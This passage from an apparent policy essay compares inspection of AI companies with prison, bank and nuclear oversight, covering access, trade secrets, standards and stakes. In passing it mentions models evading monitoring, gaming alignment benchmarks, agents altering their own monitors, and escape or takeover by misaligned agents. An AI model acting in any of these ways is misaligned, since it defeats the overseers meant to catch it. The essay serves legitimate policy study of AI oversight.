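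Access to records may matter more than entry. *Patel* suggests that officials can demand a business's records without a warrant if the business first has a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. That delay could give a junkyard time to move a stolen car, but it would do little harm at an AI company if the law required the company to preserve the relevant logs as soon as the demand arrived.

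The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't stop a company from inviting METR in. If Congress made embedded evaluators compulsory, as Amodei proposes, courts might treat them as acting for the government, and the amendment would then apply to them. Illinois's SB 315 largely avoids this question by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The company chooses the auditor, so nobody has to enter without its consent. But letting companies choose their auditors is close to the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat.

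EU lawmakers have less excuse for choosing to leave unannounced inspections out of the AI Act, because the European Commission already makes unannounced visits to companies' offices in cartel cases.

Inspecting an AI company could also expose valuable trade secrets, which prisons rarely have. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property, which the government may have to pay for if it discloses them after promising not to. Monsanto had a much weaker claim over data it had submitted knowing that officials might disclose it. An AI statute should therefore say from the start what inspectors may see and publish.

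Other fields also have ways to let outsiders read confidential material without taking it away. GovAI describes patent cases in which the other side's reviewers read source code on a secured computer without removing copies, and every session is logged. European Central Bank inspectors get a lockable room in the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to its systems. GovAI also suggests a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. It argues that, with strict enough rules, evaluators might be less likely than the company's own staff to take secrets to a rival, since employees may be free to move there directly.

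Courts can also override confidentiality promises. After a security breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its forensic consultant's report. A court could order the disclosure of an evaluator's report too, which gives companies a reason to want it vague. A contract can require the evaluator to warn the company and ask the court for protection, but the court doesn't have to grant it.

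### No agreed cell size

Prison inspectors can check some conditions against numerical standards. The CPT's minimum living space is six square metres for a prisoner in a single cell and four per person in a shared one, not counting the toilet area. The UN's Nelson Mandela Rules prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 consecutive days. Standards this specific are hard for a prison governor to dispute, even if he or she disputes an inspector's measurements.

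An evaluator has no such figure for how often a model may try to get around its monitoring, or how much of its work people should check. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) raises similar doubts about the state of the science. Cotra thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, for example, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the model safer or just taught it to game the benchmark.

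Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how evaluators can get useful results from their new access. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has "exactly the same effect" as giving them nothing, because either way they can't get anything done. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

Suppose a company gives evaluators every monitoring alert from the past two months, and the number rose from 200 in the first month to 400 in the second. The agents may be behaving worse, the monitor may have improved, or the company may be running twice as many agents. The evaluators can't tell from the alerts alone whether the company has become safer. They would also need the number of agents and a test of how much the monitor catches.

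This difference weakens the recommendation, because a company can reasonably ask what standard it has failed to meet. The CPT didn't have every standard when it started, and developed some of them by seeing many prisons. It made its first visits in 1990 and published its full statement on cell space in 2015. AI evaluators could also develop standards as they gain experience, but they would need to do it in less than 25 years.

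Treating narrow and broad questions differently could speed up progress. Apollo Research favours having companies make claims that evaluators can disprove, which works for a narrow claim such as "Every internal agent's traffic reaches a monitor." Whether a model would try to escape human control is an open scientific question, so Cotra's proposal to concentrate on gathering new evidence suits it better.

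The AI Evaluator Forum wants each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ. Disagreement would be useful while standards are immature. If three teams read the same logs and one counts five serious incidents while another counts 40, "serious" isn't yet defined well enough to use in a law.

### A few companies and one catastrophe

England's prison inspectorate can compare dozens of similar institutions. If 35 prisons answer emergency cell bells promptly and five don't, those five will struggle to argue that it can't be done. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, and one of them, Nvidia, is best known for making chips. With so few, evaluators can't easily tell a bad company from an unusual one. They also can't anonymize companies well, because readers will guess which one "Company B" is.

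Comparing teams within a company would help, as would sending the same evaluators to several companies, which METR did in its spring pilot. The small number of companies also makes a permanent presence at each one feasible, since teams of six at six companies would need 36 people, far fewer than the 1,030 volunteers who monitor English prisons.

The difference in stakes is harder to repair. Suppose that visitors notice a given abuse on 60% of their visits. If the abuse continues for years and each visit gives them a fresh chance, three visits would find it with a probability of

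1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%.

The misses at Whorlton Hall weren't independent like this, but prison visitors usually get another chance. If a catastrophe gives only one warning, visible during one visit, the probability stays at 60% and there may be nothing left to inspect afterwards. Amodei worried in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such a forecast is very uncertain, but recommending improvements after an event like that would be a poor response.

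Preventive visits alone can't make up for this. A rule could help by requiring a company to produce certain evidence before it takes a dangerous step, such as giving agents permission to change the code that monitors them. Prison visitors don't approve each new arrival or change of regime. But nuclear regulators do require approval before some changes, and bank supervisors can restrict a bank while its problems remain unsolved.

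### What other inspectors can do

| Inspectors | Powers on site | What they check against | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison visitors under OPCAT | Enter every part of the place and interview people in private | Human rights standards | Recommendations and publicity |
| US bank examiners | Examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath | Rules on capital, lending and risk management | Orders, fines, removal of managers, closure of the bank |
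| US resident nuclear inspectors | Go wherever regular plant staff can go | The plant's licence and technical limits | Fines, or an order to shut down |
| International nuclear inspectors | Visit agreed points in declared facilities, and use seals and cameras | The state's own accounts of its nuclear material | A report to the UN Security Council |

Amodei chose bank examination as his model, and there is some evidence that it works. *Supervision Matters* (2026) summarises recent research in slides from a conference that Columbia University held with the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group. It reports that supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail. Examiners add information that isn't in public data, and they add more when they work on site or nearby. Enforcement limits the risks that weak banks take, and earlier intervention makes failures cheaper for the deposit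 insurer, although it also reduces lending. The AI equivalent of reduced lending would be slower research, which Amodei at least says he wants.

Banking also shows that inspection can fail when inspectors find a problem but don't press hard enough to get it fixed. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) starts with the spring of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic became three of the four largest bank failures in US history. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors could have imposed tougher measures but moved too slowly, and then depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. AI evaluators have even less time than bank supervisors and no power to impose such measures.

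Bank examination reports and ratings are confidential by law, so copying bank supervision in full would give outside scientists less information than METR now publishes. Examiners also know roughly what a failing bank looks like because banks have failed for centuries, while inspectors of AI companies would have no comparably long record to learn from.

AI is making supervision harder even in finance. Juneja and Sane (2026) point out in *Supervising what you cannot inspect* that a bank's traditional credit scorecard was a short list of factors with fixed weights, which a supervisor could read and trace back to the bank's documents. Banks now rent AI models that keep changing, so a supervisor can no longer establish trust this way. Amodei's precedent of financial supervision is therefore weakest where banks depend on AI models like the ones his company sells.

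Resident nuclear inspectors are in some ways a better model than prison and psychiatric inspectors. Federal rules (10 C.F.R. § 50.70) require a plant to give them rent-free office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". This is the "employee-like access" that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, except that the plant can't withdraw it. According to Kwon and Casper, the inspectors can also see monitoring data in real time.

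The same rule forbids plant staff to announce an inspector's presence to others unless the inspector asks them to. An AI company could copy this rule almost word for word to stop the staff who log evaluators' activity from warning the team being evaluated.

A nuclear plant also needs a licence to operate, and its owner accepts inspection as a condition of that licence, which avoids much of the argument over warrants. But Executive Order 14409 disclaims mandatory licensing for AI models, and a licence has to specify technical limits. Engineers know what temperature and pressure a reactor vessel can stand, but nobody knows the equivalent limits for a group of agents with access to a training cluster.

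Inspectors based at a site can still miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only an inner lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressurised water. The plant had resident inspectors, and a few months earlier the regulator had considered ordering it to shut down for an inspection but let it run for several more weeks.

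International nuclear safeguards match the stakes best, because they protect outsiders from a rare disaster. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether a government's nuclear material is where the government reports it to be, not whether the government is trustworthy. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state could use to make a bomb, and designs its checks to detect a loss of that size in time.

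The IAEA has had to accept limits in return. GovAI notes that states must consent to each individual inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets, and may send their own representatives with the inspectors. Under the standard IAEA agreement, repeated refusals can go to the agency's board, which stops a state from objecting to every inspector. It might be acceptable to let an AI company object to a particular evaluator if the company had to give a security reason and couldn't choose the replacement.

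Safeguards also show why an incomplete inventory is dangerous. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited declared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, while a secret weapons programme used other buildings there. The agency responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. Where a state accepts it, inspectors can ask to enter other buildings on a site they are already visiting, normally with as little as two hours' notice. They can also take swabs, which are useful because traces of uranium are very hard to clean away in two hours. Tamper-proof logs could similarly preserve evidence of how an AI company used its models.

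The IAEA's accounting works because removing eight kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves the store eight kilograms short. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a count of the company's models would still balance after a theft or an escape. Inspectors could count the chips and computing time needed to run a copy, but only at sites they knew about, and those counts wouldn't show what the model was doing.
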